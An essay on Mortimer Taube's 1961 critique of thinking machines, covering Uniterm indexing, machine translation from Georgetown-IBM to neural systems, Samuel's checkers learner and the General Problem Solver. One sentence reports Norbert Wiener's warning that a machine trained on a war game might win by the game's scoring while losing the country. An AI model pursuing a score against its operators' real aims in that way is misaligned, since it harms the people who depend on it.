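# Mortimer Taube's "Computers and Common Sense" (1961) and its case against thinking machines

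## Mortimer Taube, his book and the claims he disputed

*Computers and Common Sense: The Myth of Thinking Machines* (1961) is a short book by Mortimer Taube, an American philosopher who became a librarian and then ran a company that indexed technical reports. In it Taube examined the evidence that machines could translate languages, learn as people learn, make decisions and eventually do anything an intelligent person can do. He judged the evidence poor. His explanation was that a machine works by rules for handling symbols, and that nobody can reduce translating or learning to such rules. The book came out eleven years before Hubert Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do*, a much better-known philosophical attack on artificial intelligence (AI). Garvey (2021), in *The "General Problem Solver" Does Not Exist*, calls Taube's book "mostly forgotten" and thinks it worth recovering, partly because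 of who wrote it.

### Taube and the Uniterm system

Taube (1910–1965) came from Jersey City and studied philosophy at the University of Chicago. He earned a doctorate in philosophy at Berkeley in 1935 and a certificate in librarianship there a year later, according to *Mortimer Taube* (1998), a biographical page in an online index of information science pioneers. His first book was about the problem of causation and its origins in seventeenth-century philosophy. After working in several college libraries, he joined the Library of Congress in 1944 and headed its Science and Technology Project from 1947 to 1949. He then moved to the US Atomic Energy Commission, which he left in 1952 to run his own firm, Documentation Incorporated.

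In the mid-twentieth century, indexing, storing and retrieving technical literature was called "documentation". It is now part of information science. Research during and after the war had produced more reports than libraries could catalogue by the old methods. Vieira and Karpinski (2024) report in *Mortimer Taube and his legacy* that in 1947 the descriptive cataloguing of a single title took an average of two hours and twenty minutes.

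Taube's answer was the Uniterm system. A conventional cataloguer filed a report under a few ready-made subject headings. A Uniterm indexer picked out the single words that named the report's main concepts, kept one card for each word, and wrote the report's number on every card that applied. Suppose a library holds three reports: number 118 on the wear of steel bearings in a bronze housing, number 204 on the corrosion of steel hulls, and number 311 on the lubrication of bronze bearings. The card for "steel" then carries the numbers 118 and 204, and the card for "bearings" carries 118 and 311. An engineer looking for reports on steel bearings pulls those two cards, looks for a number on both, and finds 118. In set theory, this is the intersection of the two lists. Taube called the general method coordinate indexing and kept the name Uniterm for this manual version. In 1953, he and a colleague,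 Irma Wachtel, used the algebra of George Boole and Ernst Schröder to set out its logic.

The bearings in this example come from an early critic, G. E. Randall, who pointed out in *Practicality of Coordinate Indexing* (1954) that a reader looking for bronze bearings would also find the report about steel bearings in a bronze housing. In the little library above, the cards for "bronze" and "bearings" share the numbers 311 and 118, and 118 is a false lead because the indexer recorded the words but not the relation between them. Taube replied in the same issue. He granted the problem in theory, but his firm's own studies had found false matches too rare to matter. The firm had by then indexed over 20,000 documents, while Randall had looked at 45 cards. Taube also corrected Randall on how to search, explaining that one compares the cards for two terms, checks the numbers they share against the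 card for a third, and so on. Large libraries still adopted the system. Sanford and Theriault, in *Problems in the Application of Uniterm Coordinate Indexing* (1956), wrote that the library of the National Security Agency had catalogued more than 70,000 documents for its Uniterm index.

Comparing cards doesn't require knowing what a bearing is, so it is a good job for a machine. Taube saw this early. In 1949 he proposed a device that would carry catalogue cards on a moving belt past a photoelectric cell and copy the entries it needed. In 1952 he, Wachtel and C. D. Gull argued that any indexing meant for machine searching had to be coordinate indexing, though a coordinate index could be used without machines. His firm wrote a report for the Office of Naval Research in 1954 on mechanizing the method, and he later published experiments with the IBM 9900, a machine for comparing index entries.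 The review *Storing and Retrieving Information* lists six volumes on storage and retrieval that he had written, compiled or edited by 1959.

Garvey describes Taube as an "information processing" insider who criticized AI on behalf of the public good. Taube did not oppose computers, and it would be odd to read his book as a humanist's protest against them. He had also run into the limits of his own machines. In 1955 he hoped to develop a single method for searching by association, so that a query would also bring up documents related in thought to the ones it matched, but he never produced it. In Vieira and Karpinski's reading, he came to see that such a search was a search for ideas and depended on meaning, while the machines of the day only searched for documents.

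### The book and its targets

The book is 136 pages long and sold for $3.75. It has eight chapters and an addendum. Chapter 1, "Mechanization and Formalization", is the introduction, and chapter 2 is about the use of mere possibility as a guide to what scientists should work on. Chapter 3 covers machine translation, chapter 4 covers machines that learn, and chapter 5 covers what linguists claimed for their analysis of language. Chapters 6 and 7 are about the relations between people and machines, with chapter 7 focusing on defence. In chapter 8 Taube set out his own view that meaning is a continuum, and in the addendum he discussed "scientific aberrations".

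The chapter lengths suggest Taube's priorities. Translation, linguistics and meaning (chapters 3, 5 and 8) take up about 55 of the 117 pages before the addendum, and learning machines only eleven. He used "scientific aberration" to mean an enterprise that has the standing of science but no sound results. He warned readers in the introduction that his argument would at times be hard to follow, and blamed this on the work he was criticizing: "if the fox twists and turns, so must the hound."

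The oldest of the projects Taube disputed was translation by computer, or mechanical translation, which the mathematician Warren Weaver proposed in 1947. Lehmann explains in *Machine Translation Resurrected* that the idea was attractive because a language is a system of signs, and a computer seemed able to manipulate signs the way it manipulated numbers. According to *The Dawn of Mechanical Translation* (1960), a hundred people in twenty organizations had brought the work to the stage of "rough models" by September 1960. Before Taube, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel (1959) had reviewed twelve American research groups and called fully automatic, high-quality translation an unreasonable aim, though he expected partly mechanized commercial translation before long.

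The evidence for machine learning came from games. When Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described a chess-playing machine in *Scientific American* in February 1950, he said its chief weakness was that it would not learn by its mistakes. By 1959 Arthur Samuel of IBM had a checkers program that improved with play, and "learning machine" had become a common phrase.

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon offered their General Problem Solver (GPS), a program of the late 1950s, as a simulation of how people solve problems. Bardi (2024), in *Mortimer Taube's Critique of AI*, counts GPS among Taube's central targets. The background to this work was Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to replace the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether an interrogator, exchanging typed messages with a person and a machine, could tell which was which.

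Other writers feared the prospect. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960) warned that a machine trained on a war game might win by the game's scoring while losing the country. Taube replied that year in a letter to the journal *Science*. According to Vieira and Karpinski, he complained that Wiener discussed chess-playing machines and learning machines side by side and so invited readers to misunderstand what learning machines were. Wiener and the enthusiasts both assumed that machines learn, and Taube wanted his book to refute that assumption.

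The last of the claims concerned defence. The US Air Force had built a network of radars and computers, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, to direct its fighters against bombers. Writing about large computer-centred control systems in general, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) remarked dryly in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* that "semi-automatic" systems had started out to be fully automatic and fallen short. He wrote that their human operators mostly did whatever the designers had found infeasible to automate. Taube devoted a chapter to such systems.

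### Formalization, mechanization and the main thesis

Most of Taube's case depends on two words in the title of his first chapter. To formalize a task is to state it entirely as explicit rules for handling symbols by their shape, without using their meaning. The standard example is long addition. To add 47 and 38, a child looks up 7 and 8 in a memorized table, writes 5 and carries 1, then moves left, looks up 4 and 3, adds the 1 and writes 8. A table with a hundred entries and a couple of rules for carrying and moving left are enough to add any two whole numbers. The procedure would work just as well if ten arbitrary squiggles replaced the digits, so a clerk who had never heard of numbers could follow it, and a machine made of gears can too.

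So far, only part of judging a poem has been reduced to formal rules. Anyone can count the syllables in a line or check the line endings against a rhyming dictionary. But a judge also has to decide whether an image is stale, and "mark the poem down if the image is stale" is not a rule about the shapes of letters, so whoever applies it must first understand the poem. Someone may one day break that instruction down into rules that mention only shapes. Until then, nobody has formalized the task, however many examples of good and bad poems critics can produce.

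Taube held that a task must be formalized before it can be mechanized, or carried out by a machine. Much of his argument depends on this order. If he is right, a researcher who wants a machine to translate must first find the rules of translation, and a faster computer or a larger memory will not make up for missing rules.

G. Jahoda (1962), in the review *Machine Translation*, gave a compact summary of the book for the readers of *College & Research Libraries*. He glossed "formalize" simply as "to express in terms of rules". With the tighter definition above, his summary yields this argument:

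1. A machine performs only formal operations.
2. A machine can therefore carry out a task only if someone can formalize that task.
3. No one can formalize translating, learning or understanding.
4. No machine can therefore translate, learn or understand.

Under Taube's thesis, machines can still calculate, sort and compare at any speed, and they can compare the numbers on Uniterm cards. It is less clear whether they can choose the words to put on the cards. Jahoda thought the argument also ruled out mechanized abstracting and indexing, at least by implication, and indexing was what Taube's own firm sold. On that reading, a machine could do the searching, but a person would still have to read the reports.

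As stated, the argument is logically valid: anyone who accepts the premises has to accept the conclusion. Its first premise was not very controversial in 1961, when programmers wrote out every instruction a computer followed, including those by which Samuel's program adjusted its own play. Taube disagreed with the people he criticized about the third premise, which has a weaker and a stronger form. Jahoda reports him as holding the weaker one, that attempts to formalize language and learning "have not been and are not likely to be successful". This judgment of past attempts and the forecast based on it support the conclusion that thinking machines are unlikely, but not the conclusion Jahoda attributes to Taube, that they are impossible.

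For the stronger conclusion, Taube needed a reason why rules could never capture these activities, and he looked for it in the nature of meaning. He thought people understand a sentence against a background that extends well beyond its words. Logicians abstract certain formal relations from that background, which is harmless until they mistake the abstraction for the whole. Taube called this mistake "the basic error of formalism" in a passage that Bardi quotes from the last chapter. According to Vieira and Karpinski, he concluded that a machine will never understand human language as such and can deal with it only as a code or an artificial language.

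## Meaning and mechanical translation

### The Georgetown-IBM demonstration

Taube wrote that a machine could deal with human language only as a code. By then, newspapers had been reporting for seven years on a machine that translated Russian. On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian keyed in Russian sentences in Latin letters, and an IBM 701 computer printed them in English. A typical output was "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes." Hutchins, in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, lists 65 sentences connected with the event, many of them about chemistry. The system had 250 dictionary entries, counting word stems and endings separately, and six rules of grammar.

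The linguist Paul Garvin worked out the rules. For example, the Russian preposition *o* can mean "about" or "of". The machine's dictionary tagged *nauka*, "science", with 242 and *o* with 141. When the program reached a 141, it searched backwards for a 241 or a 242. After a 241 it printed the first English meaning stored for *o*, and after a 242 it printed the second, so *nauka o* came out as "science of". The program only compared numbers, which Garvin had assigned using his knowledge of Russian.

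Leon Dostert of Georgetown University, who led the project with IBM's Cuthbert Hurd, had first tried the procedure on people. In a passage that Asia Times quotes, he described how people who knew no Russian produced correct English sentences by following written look-up instructions. So Garvin and Dostert had formalized translation, in the full sense of the word, for these sentences.

Dostert forecast that "five, perhaps three, years hence" machines might be converting meaning between several languages in important fields. He also estimated that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, which meant expanding the demonstration's vocabulary eightyfold but its rules less than seventeenfold. The demonstration provided little evidence for this estimate, because he and Garvin had picked both the sentences and the rules.

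### Bar-Hillel and the box in the pen

In June 1952 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was probably the only person in the world who spent more than half his working time on mechanical translation. By the end of 1958 the field employed the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time people and cost about three million dollars a year, according to his survey *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), which he based on visits to most of the American centres. He thought early progress had misled researchers, who had solved many problems quickly because those were the easy ones. He offered to find printed Russian sentences that any program of the near future would turn into gibberish or, worse, into sensible English with the wrong meaning.

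Bar-Hillel's best-known example is in an appendix to his survey, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*. Little John has been looking for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." Even if "pen" can mean only a writing instrument or a playpen, the sentence is ambiguous. An English reader picks the playpen without noticing the choice, because the reader knows that a toy box is too big for a fountain pen and fits easily into a playpen, although the story doesn't give those sizes.

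Warren Weaver had suggested in 1949 that the meaning of an ambiguous word becomes clear from enough of the words on either side of it. Bar-Hillel agreed, but only for intelligent readers, who also use their own knowledge. Having a program look for words on a related subject would not help either. A program that used "inkstand" as a clue would correctly choose the writing instrument in "The pen was in the inkstand", but would wrongly choose it in "The inkstand was in the pen" too.

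Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually replied that the machine should be given the missing knowledge. He called this "utterly chimerical", since it meant supplying a universal encyclopedia, and even that would be too small. Anyone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, and so on without end. People infer such facts when they need them, and he knew of no serious scheme for making a machine infer them in the same circumstances. This is a good argument against the programs of 1960, but it doesn't support his stronger claim that no "imaginable" program could choose the right meaning of "pen".

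Margaret Masterman, who worked on translation by thesaurus at Cambridge, called the argument "all but self-refuting" because in her experience English speakers did not understand the test sentence either (Masterman 1959). She added that Bar-Hillel had forgotten that a thesaurus could have an entry for the word "in". Even if it could, and the entry required a container to be larger than its contents, the program would still need a source for the sizes of boxes and pens. The difficulty also arises in scientific writing. In *The Future of Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1962) took an example from physics, "slow neutrons and protons", where a translator has to know whether the protons are slow too.

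Bar-Hillel also explained why researchers kept thinking they were nearly finished. A Russian sentence of twenty words might start with tens of thousands of possible English versions. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves four with three renderings each, only 81 versions (3 × 3 × 3 × 3) remain, and the job looks almost done. He expected the last few words to take many times the effort already spent, and he expected that programs would never settle a small remainder.

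He advised employing an editor. The machine would offer alternatives wherever it could not decide, and the editor would choose between them. He warned against a program that always printed the most likely translation and was right in about 95 per cent of cases, because its output would read so smoothly that nobody could tell which sentences were wrong.

### Taube's argument

If a customer would accept poor translations, or would pay an editor to improve them, Bar-Hillel had no objection to using machines. Taube's conclusion makes no such allowance. In the form in which Jahoda reports it, his argument runs:

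1. A machine can translate language A into language B only if A is formally translatable into B.
2. A is formally translatable into B only if both languages can be turned into formal elements, and the elements of A correspond one to one with the elements of B.
3. Languages cannot be turned into such elements, and there is no such correspondence.
4. No machine can therefore translate A into B.

Taube's argument needed only one of the two failures, and the failure of one-to-one correspondence is easy to confirm. Such a correspondence exists in a simple cipher, where each letter stands for one other letter, but not between Russian and English. Russian has no articles, for example, so neither *a* in "A commander gets information over a telegraph", another of the 1954 sentences, has a counterpart in the original.

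But the IBM machine did print that sentence. Its rule for *o* gave one Russian word two English renderings and used a neighbouring tag to choose between them. A program needs some way of getting from a sentence in its context to an acceptable rendering, and it can do that without a one-to-one correspondence, as human translators do. The requirement in the second premise, as Jahoda states it, is therefore too strong, and the evidence against it was seven years old when Taube's book came out.

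A more charitable reading takes the elements to be senses rather than words. "Pen" the instrument and "pen" the enclosure are then two elements, and each may have its own French equivalent, which makes one-to-one correspondence seem less absurd. But the machine still has to work out from the printed characters which sense is meant, which is Bar-Hillel's problem again. On this reading, the whole argument depends on the claim that nobody can turn a language into formal elements.

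### Meaning as a continuum

Taube gives his grounds for that claim in his last chapter, using the example "this stone is grey" in a passage that Bardi quotes. A logician would say that the sentence assigns one property to one object. Taube held that its meaning also includes "negative prehensions of what the stone is not". The term comes from the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who used "prehension" for the way one thing takes account of another, and "negative prehension" for the way it shuts another out. Calling the stone grey sets it against everything else it might have been, and these unspoken alternatives form what Taube called a "penumbra". He wrote that people recognize the penumbra when they enjoy a poem but tend to forget it when they ask whether a statement is true.

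Taube added that experience is "primarily aesthetic, an affair of feeling and not logic". In Bardi's summary, Taube saw meaning as a continuum that nobody can reduce to a number or a logical unit.

Colour words lend this some support, though the example is not Taube's. In traditional Welsh, *glas* covered blue and some greens and greys, while *llwyd* covered other greys and some browns. A translator putting "this stone is grey" into traditional Welsh has to know which grey the writer meant, and the sentence doesn't contain that information. The range of "grey" depends on the other English colour words, and no traditional Welsh word covers the same range.

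The claim that a machine could not make the choice needs further argument. Logicians do leave out most of experience, as Taube complained, but so does a translation. A road map omits smells and weather and still gets drivers to the right town. Taube needed to show that translators need what formal treatment leaves out, and the stone example doesn't show that for a Russian article about coal.

Continuity itself is not an obstacle either. A year after Taube's book, Quillian's *A Revised Design for an Understanding Machine* (1962) proposed storing word meanings as readings on continuous scales. "Yellow" would be a region on each of three scales, for hue, brightness and saturation. On the same plan, "grey" would be a region of low saturation and middling brightness, and *glas* and *llwyd* would be regions that each partly overlapped it. Quillian treated "very" as an operation that pushes a reading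 further from the normal point of its scale. He guessed that 50 to 100 basic scales would cover every concept that people can put into words.

Quillian meant the scheme to supply what Bar-Hillel had found missing. For example, the words "loan", "salary" and "bankruptcy" are all clues that a "bank" is the kind that keeps money. They have no spelling in common that a program could look for, but they all refer to money, and a program could search for that reference if their stored meanings all contained it in the same form. However, Quillian had coded only scattered words, and he admitted that the full job would be gigantic and tedious.

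Taube made a related complaint about linguists in a chapter called "The Claims of Linguistic Analysis". According to Bardi, the writers he engaged with included Noam Chomsky. Chomsky had recently argued that the standard formal model, which divides a sentence into phrases and the phrases into smaller parts, cannot describe a language adequately without rules for transforming one structure into another. Bar-Hillel thought this explained why most attempts to mechanize grammatical analysis had fallen short, and he doubted that anyone could soon turn the new theory into a mechanical procedure. A critic of formal linguistics could find some support here, but Chomsky's argument is a poor reason to conclude that all formal descriptions must fail, because he criticized one in order to replace it with a richer one.

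### From ALPAC to trained systems

For some years the results supported Taube's view. Yngve (1964), who ran the translation group at MIT, wrote that simple word-for-word substitution had proved "extremely disappointing" and did not seem useful at all. Bar-Hillel had judged the method less harshly, since an expert reader could usually get the gist of a scientific paper from its output.

In 1966, the year after Taube died, the US National Academy of Sciences' Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. It saw no immediate prospect of a useful system. The finding on cost is plausible. Bar-Hillel had put the price of human translation from Russian at one to three cents a word, and the price of keypunching the Russian text for a machine at about half a cent a word. Keypunching alone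 could therefore cost between a sixth and a half as much as human translation.

American funding for machine translation largely stopped for more than a decade. ALPAC had also made positive recommendations, but Kay (1973) reports that nobody acted on them. The committee confirmed Taube's low opinion of the results but did not adopt his explanation. An appendix to its report, *Machine Translation and Linguistics*, opens with the prediction that computational linguistics will revolutionize the study of language, which Taube is unlikely to have endorsed.

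Researchers at IBM revived the subject around 1990 by a route that Bar-Hillel had advised against. He had thought that people overrated statistics, and that a machine should never choose a rendering just because it was the most frequent. The IBM group wrote no rules of translation. They took a large body of text that existed in both French and English and had a program estimate probabilities from it. To translate a source sentence *s*, the program looks for the target sentence *t* that gives the largest value of

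P(*t*) × P(*s* | *t*).

The first factor is the probability of *t* as a sentence of the target language. The second is the probability that someone translating *t* would have written *s*.

Suppose such a program has to translate "The box was in the pen" into French, where a writing pen is a *stylo* and a playpen is a *parc*. The figures are invented. Suppose "pen" translates *stylo* 60 per cent of the time but *parc* only 2 per cent of the time, because *parc* usually means a park. Suppose also that the French sentence with *parc* is 100 times as probable as the one with *stylo*. The program scores *stylo* at 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and *parc* at 0.02 × 100 = 2, so it correctly chooses *parc*.

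It may have done so for a bad reason. Early systems estimated the probability of a sentence from about three words at a time. Such a program prefers *dans le parc* to *dans le stylo* because French writers often mention being in the park. It would make the same choice for "The ink was in the pen", since "ink" lies outside its three-word window. Bar-Hillel had predicted this kind of failure when he wrote of an arbitrary procedure "whose futility would show itself in the next example".

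Later systems, built on neural networks, take in the whole passage. They represent each word by a long list of numbers, which a training program adjusts using vast amounts of text. These numbers resemble Quillian's scales, except that no one decides what the scales are or codes the words by hand. No one enters the sizes of toy boxes either. But people write about toys in playpens and ink in pens, so a network trained on enough of their writing can choose a different meaning of "pen" in each of the two sentences, and current systems get little John's story right.

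In 2025 the organizers of machine translation's main yearly comparison, held at the Conference on Machine Translation, deliberately chose harder texts because they could no longer learn enough about the best systems from easier ones. Translation quality still drops for languages with little written text to train on. The remaining errors are often the kind Bar-Hillel feared in his "95 per cent" machine, fluent sentences that give a reader no hint that anything is wrong.

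### Formal steps and written rules

Taube's thesis joins two ideas, and only the first holds for these systems. The first is that a computer carries out only formal steps. That was true of the IBM 701, and it is true of a neural network, which multiplies and adds numbers without regard to what they stand for. The second is that people must state the rules of a task before a machine can perform it. Programmers do write explicit rules for a trained translator, but these specify how to adjust numbers in response to examples and contain nothing about pens or prepositions.

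Taube's argument fails under both a broad and a narrow meaning of "formalize", though a different premise is false in each case. A defender of Taube could reasonably call the finished network a formalization of translation, made up of billions of numbers. But then translation can be formalized, which Taube denied, even if people can't write the formalization out themselves. If "formalize" instead means that a person states the rules, he may still be right that no one can formalize translation, but machines can translate without those rules.

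Unlike Taube, Bar-Hillel allowed for an exception. In the same survey he remarked that no machine would ever produce high-quality translations consistently unless its program enabled it to learn, "in a sophisticated sense of this word". This remark is hard to reconcile with his claim about every imaginable program, and it has held up much better than that claim.

### Translating without understanding

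A defender of Taube can still deny that a machine which translates well understands what it translates. Dostert's volunteers, for example, turned Russian into correct English without understanding any of the Russian. Readers are bad judges of whether a machine understands. The linguist Emily Bender warns in *Meaning making with artificial interlocutors and risks of language technology* (2021) that people are remarkably quick to find meaning in language and to imagine a mind behind it. She thinks artificial agents have at best a limited capacity to mean anything by their words, and that some language systems have none.

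The comparison has limits, because the volunteers depended on rules that Garvin had fitted to a few dozen sentences and could not have translated an unfamiliar page of Russian. Bar-Hillel chose his examples so that only someone who knew about boxes and pens could get them right. A system that handles such cases in passages nobody prepared must have something that serves the same function as that knowledge, whatever its source.

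Whether machine translation counts as understanding depends on what understanding requires. If it requires what Taube described, a background of felt experience in which a stone's greyness stands out against everything the stone is not, then no translation test could count against him. But the agencies that funded the research wanted readable English translations of Russian chemistry, and Taube told them in his book that no machine would provide these.

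## Learning, chess and the General Problem Solver

### The exchange in *Science*

Taube had already argued about chess the year before the book came out. Wiener published his warning about automation in *Science* in May 1960, and much of it depended on game-playing machines. The simplest kind, he explained, scores each possible move by adding up weighted factors, such as pieces won and freedom to move, and makes the move with the highest total. Its weights never change, so a trick that beats it once will beat it again. A learning machine also keeps a record of past games. Now and then it stops playing, works out which weights would have fitted the won games best, and plays on with those.

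Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play such machines could beat their programmers at checkers, though they were clumsy at finishing a won game. He added that they played chess like a fair amateur. The checkers program learned, but the chess programs of the 1950s did not, so Taube had some reason to complain that Wiener had mixed up the two kinds of machine.

Taube's letter, "Computers and Game-Playing", also made the much larger claim that machines do not play games at all. A chess player sees at a glance that the line between two pieces is empty, he argued, but a machine has to calculate it, and the calculation is "not identical to the visual recognition". He thought much of the enjoyment of chess came from how the pieces are laid out. In the usual sense of the word "game", he wrote, machines "cannot play chess any more than they can play football", and he thought people could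 say otherwise only because "computer enthusiasts with nothing more serious to do" had redefined the word.

Taube was wrong to call the emptiness of a line in chess an "analog" relationship that a digital machine can only approximate. If one rook stands on a1 and another on a8, the line between them is empty when there is nothing on the six squares from a2 to a7. A machine that checks all six gets the exact answer. The player and the machine find this out in different ways, but so do different people. Blind players feel the pieces, and masters of blindfold chess have no board in front of them, yet nobody thinks they are playing a different game.

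The psychiatrist Eliot Slater had set a more modest requirement ten years earlier. In *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility* (1950), he wrote that for a person and a machine to play the same game, the concepts that direct them need only "a certain equivalence". Checking six squares and seeing an empty line are equivalent in this sense because they always give the same answer.

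A better argument for Taube's conclusion that chess programs don't play chess can be built on an example from the game designer Frank Lantz's *How to Play a Game*. Lantz imagines a card printed with the best way to play blackjack. A person who follows the card is playing blackjack, but the card isn't, because it is only a strategy for a player to use. Perhaps a chess program is just a very elaborate card. But somebody has to read the card and act on it, while a chess program keeps track of the position and picks each move itself. Whether that counts as playing depends on whether a player must also care about winning or enjoy the game, and Taube's remark about enjoyment suggests he thought a player must.

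### Learning the rules and learning to play

Jahoda reports that Taube distinguished learning the rules of chess from learning to play it. A beginner can learn the rules in an afternoon and still play badly for years. Taube accepted that the rules could be formalized "at a cost", but denied that learning to play could be mechanized. According to Jahoda, he estimated the cost at 10¹²⁰ instructions for a forty-move game.

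The same figure appears in Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). A player usually has about 30 legal moves, and the opponent has about 30 replies to each, which makes 900 continuations, or roughly 1,000. Chess players count a move by each side as one move, so a forty-move game contains forty such pairs. The number of possible games is then about

1,000⁴⁰ = (10³)⁴⁰ = 10¹²⁰.

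A machine that examined a million games a second would need about 3 × 10¹⁰⁶ years to examine every possible chess game. A later estimate on the Chessprogramming wiki, which assumes 35 choices at each of 80 turns, is 10¹²³ games.

Shannon was counting possible chess games, not the instructions in a program. A program to examine every game needs only the rules of chess and an instruction to keep trying the next move, so it could fit on a few pages, though it would never finish running. If Jahoda reports Taube correctly, Taube either confused the two numbers or meant the instructions the machine would carry out rather than those a programmer would write.

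The figure does rule out exhaustive search. Shannon instead proposed looking a few moves ahead and scoring the resulting positions. Looking two moves ahead for each side means examining about 1,000², or a million, continuations, which would take the machine described above one second. A program can also follow only the three most promising moves at each turn, which lets it look eight turns ahead by examining 3⁸, or 6,561, continuations. The rule for choosing those three is a heuristic, a rule of thumb that narrows a search without guaranteeing a solution, and it will sometimes discard the winning move.

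If the number of possibilities proved that machines cannot play chess, it would also prove that grandmasters cannot, because people don't search exhaustively either. Wiener called an exhaustive search "humanly impossible" and added that it might not even be the best policy against an opponent with his own limitations.

The idea that playing well is always beyond formal rules also had an old counterexample. Shannon described a 1914 machine, built by the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres y Quevedo, that played a king and rook against a lone king and forced checkmate. Explicit rules for this ending exist, and someone who has learned them has learned to play it. Nobody had such rules for a whole game, so a programmer had to guess how much each feature of a position was worth. Taube's distinction would have had some force if programs could never improve on those guesses.

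### Samuel's checkers program

The best evidence that machines could learn was Arthur Samuel's checkers program, described in 1959. The program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached. Samuel fixed the value of having more pieces than the opponent, to give the program a goal. The rest of the score was a weighted sum of up to 16 features, drawn from a list of 38, and the program adjusted the weights itself.

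Suppose it uses just two features, mobility with a weight of 2 and control of the centre with a weight of 1. (The numbers are invented.) In some position the program's side is ahead by 3 on mobility and behind by 1 in the centre, so the score is

2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5.

The program then looks several moves ahead, scores the positions there with the same formula, and works back on the assumption that both sides choose their best moves. Suppose this gives 9. The second score is usually better because it takes account of what happens next, so 5 was too low. Since mobility had raised the first score and the centre had lowered it, the error is some evidence that mobility deserves more weight and the centre less. Samuel's program kept a tally of such evidence over many moves and set the weights from it. It also replaced features that proved of little use with others from the list.

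For practice, one copy of the program changed its weights while playing a second copy whose weights stayed fixed. When the learning copy won, the second copy adopted its weights.

Samuel reported that after eight to ten hours of this the program could play better checkers than he did. In 1962 it won a game against Robert Nealey, a strong player from Connecticut, who won their rematch the next year. But in 1966 the program lost all eight of its games against two contenders for the world championship.

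The program's improvement shows what is wrong with Taube's claim about learning. Samuel wrote the rules for changing the weights without knowing what the weights should be. Many people assumed that a researcher needed such knowledge. In *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, Burck (1964) quoted two MIT researchers, Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser, who observed that people often classify things on a basis "too complex to be specified explicitly". Burck concluded that a researcher who wanted to simulate human behaviour still had to specify it. Samuel partly avoided this problem, although he still had to choose the 38 features.

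In 1962 the columnist Martin Gardner described an even simpler learning machine, made of matchboxes and needing no computer, that plays a small game with three pawns on each side. Each box shows a position and contains coloured beads, one colour for each legal move. To make the machine's move, someone draws a bead at random from the box for the current position. If the machine loses, the person removes the bead for its last move. After enough games only good moves are left, although no one specified them in advance.

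If Taube had replied that removing a bead is a formal operation and so isn't really learning, his claim that machines cannot learn would have been true by definition, whatever they could do. Samuel himself had little patience with grand descriptions of his program, and in his reply to Wiener in *Science* he insisted that "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He meant that the machine had no will of its own, and he did not deny that its play improved.

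### The General Problem Solver

Newell, Shaw and Simon claimed that their General Problem Solver (GPS) solved problems the way people do, a kind of claim Samuel did not make for his checkers program. GPS compared the current state of a problem with the goal, found a difference, and looked up an operation that reduces differences of that kind. Newell and Simon called this means-ends analysis.

In a 1961 paper, *GPS, a Program That Simulates Human Thought*, they demonstrated it on a problem in logic. GPS had to turn the expression "R and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R", using a list of twelve permitted rules. It went roughly as follows:

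1. GPS compares the two expressions and finds that R is on the wrong side. A table supplied with the problem lists a rule for swapping the two sides of an "and". The result is "(not-P implies Q) and R".
2. The right-hand sides now match. On the left, GPS has "implies" where it wants "or". It tries one rule for changing connectives, which does not fit an "implies". Making it fit would be as hard as the original difficulty, so GPS gives up on that rule.
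3. A second rule turns "not-P implies Q" into "P or Q", which gives "(P or Q) and R".
4. P and Q are in the wrong order, so GPS swaps them. The expression is now identical to the goal, and GPS stops.

In step 2, GPS generated a smaller problem, rejected it as unhelpful, and went back to try something else. A fixed procedure for this one problem would not need to do that.

The evidence that people worked in the same way came from what psychologists call protocols, records of what people say as they think aloud while solving a problem. The subjects were undergraduates at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, according to Skinner's history of early AI, *Building the Second Mind* (2012). Newell and Simon compared one student's remarks with GPS's steps on the same problem and found a good deal of agreement, but they also reported mismatches. For example, the student applied a rule to both halves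 of an expression at once, while GPS dealt with them separately.

According to Bardi's summary, which draws on Garvey, Taube called GPS an egregious case of scientific overreach. He objected that its abstract rules worked in controlled settings but had little to do with the way people solve problems, which depends on context. The logic experiment gives this objection some support. The student had not studied logic and worked from a printed list of rules, so he too was handling symbols by their shape. Newell and Simon had shown that a program could resemble a person doing a task that someone else had already formalized. This was weak evidence about how a person decides what to do about a leaking roof, which requires first working out what the problem is.

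Garvey called his article *The "General Problem Solver" Does Not Exist*. The title makes more sense as a denial that anything lived up to the name, since a program named GPS did exist and printed out its steps. That reading fits Garvey's description of Taube as analysing the "social construction" of GPS and other thinking machines, that is, how researchers' names and descriptions led people to see programs as more than they were. GPS was general in one respect, because it used the same method of comparing and reducing differences for every task. By 1969 George Ernst and Newell had applied it to eleven kinds of problem, including puzzles about ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river. But for each kind, people had to supply the objects, the operations and the important differences, and this preparation included much of what we would ordinarily call solving the problem.

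### Whether possibility is a reason

When a program solves a problem by means-ends analysis, people might solve it the same way, but that possibility alone is a poor reason to believe they do. Taube attacked this kind of reasoning in a passage that Bardi quotes. If scientists accept explanations "merely on the basis that they could be true", he wrote, "science becomes indistinguishable from superstition." This is a sound rule for accepting explanations. Newell and Simon partly followed it when they compared their program with a student's protocol, since the program could have failed the comparison.

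Taube was also suspicious of possibility as a reason for starting research. On page 9 he listed the questions of whether machines can translate and think alongside whether it is possible to build a perpetual motion machine, see God or have extrasensory perception. Skinner reads this as grouping AI with history's great scientific impossibilities, and finds most such arguments easy to answer. A perpetual motion machine would break the laws of thermodynamics, but no comparable law forbids a machine to translate. Taube was still reasonable to suggest that asking whether something is possible is a bad way to choose a research project.

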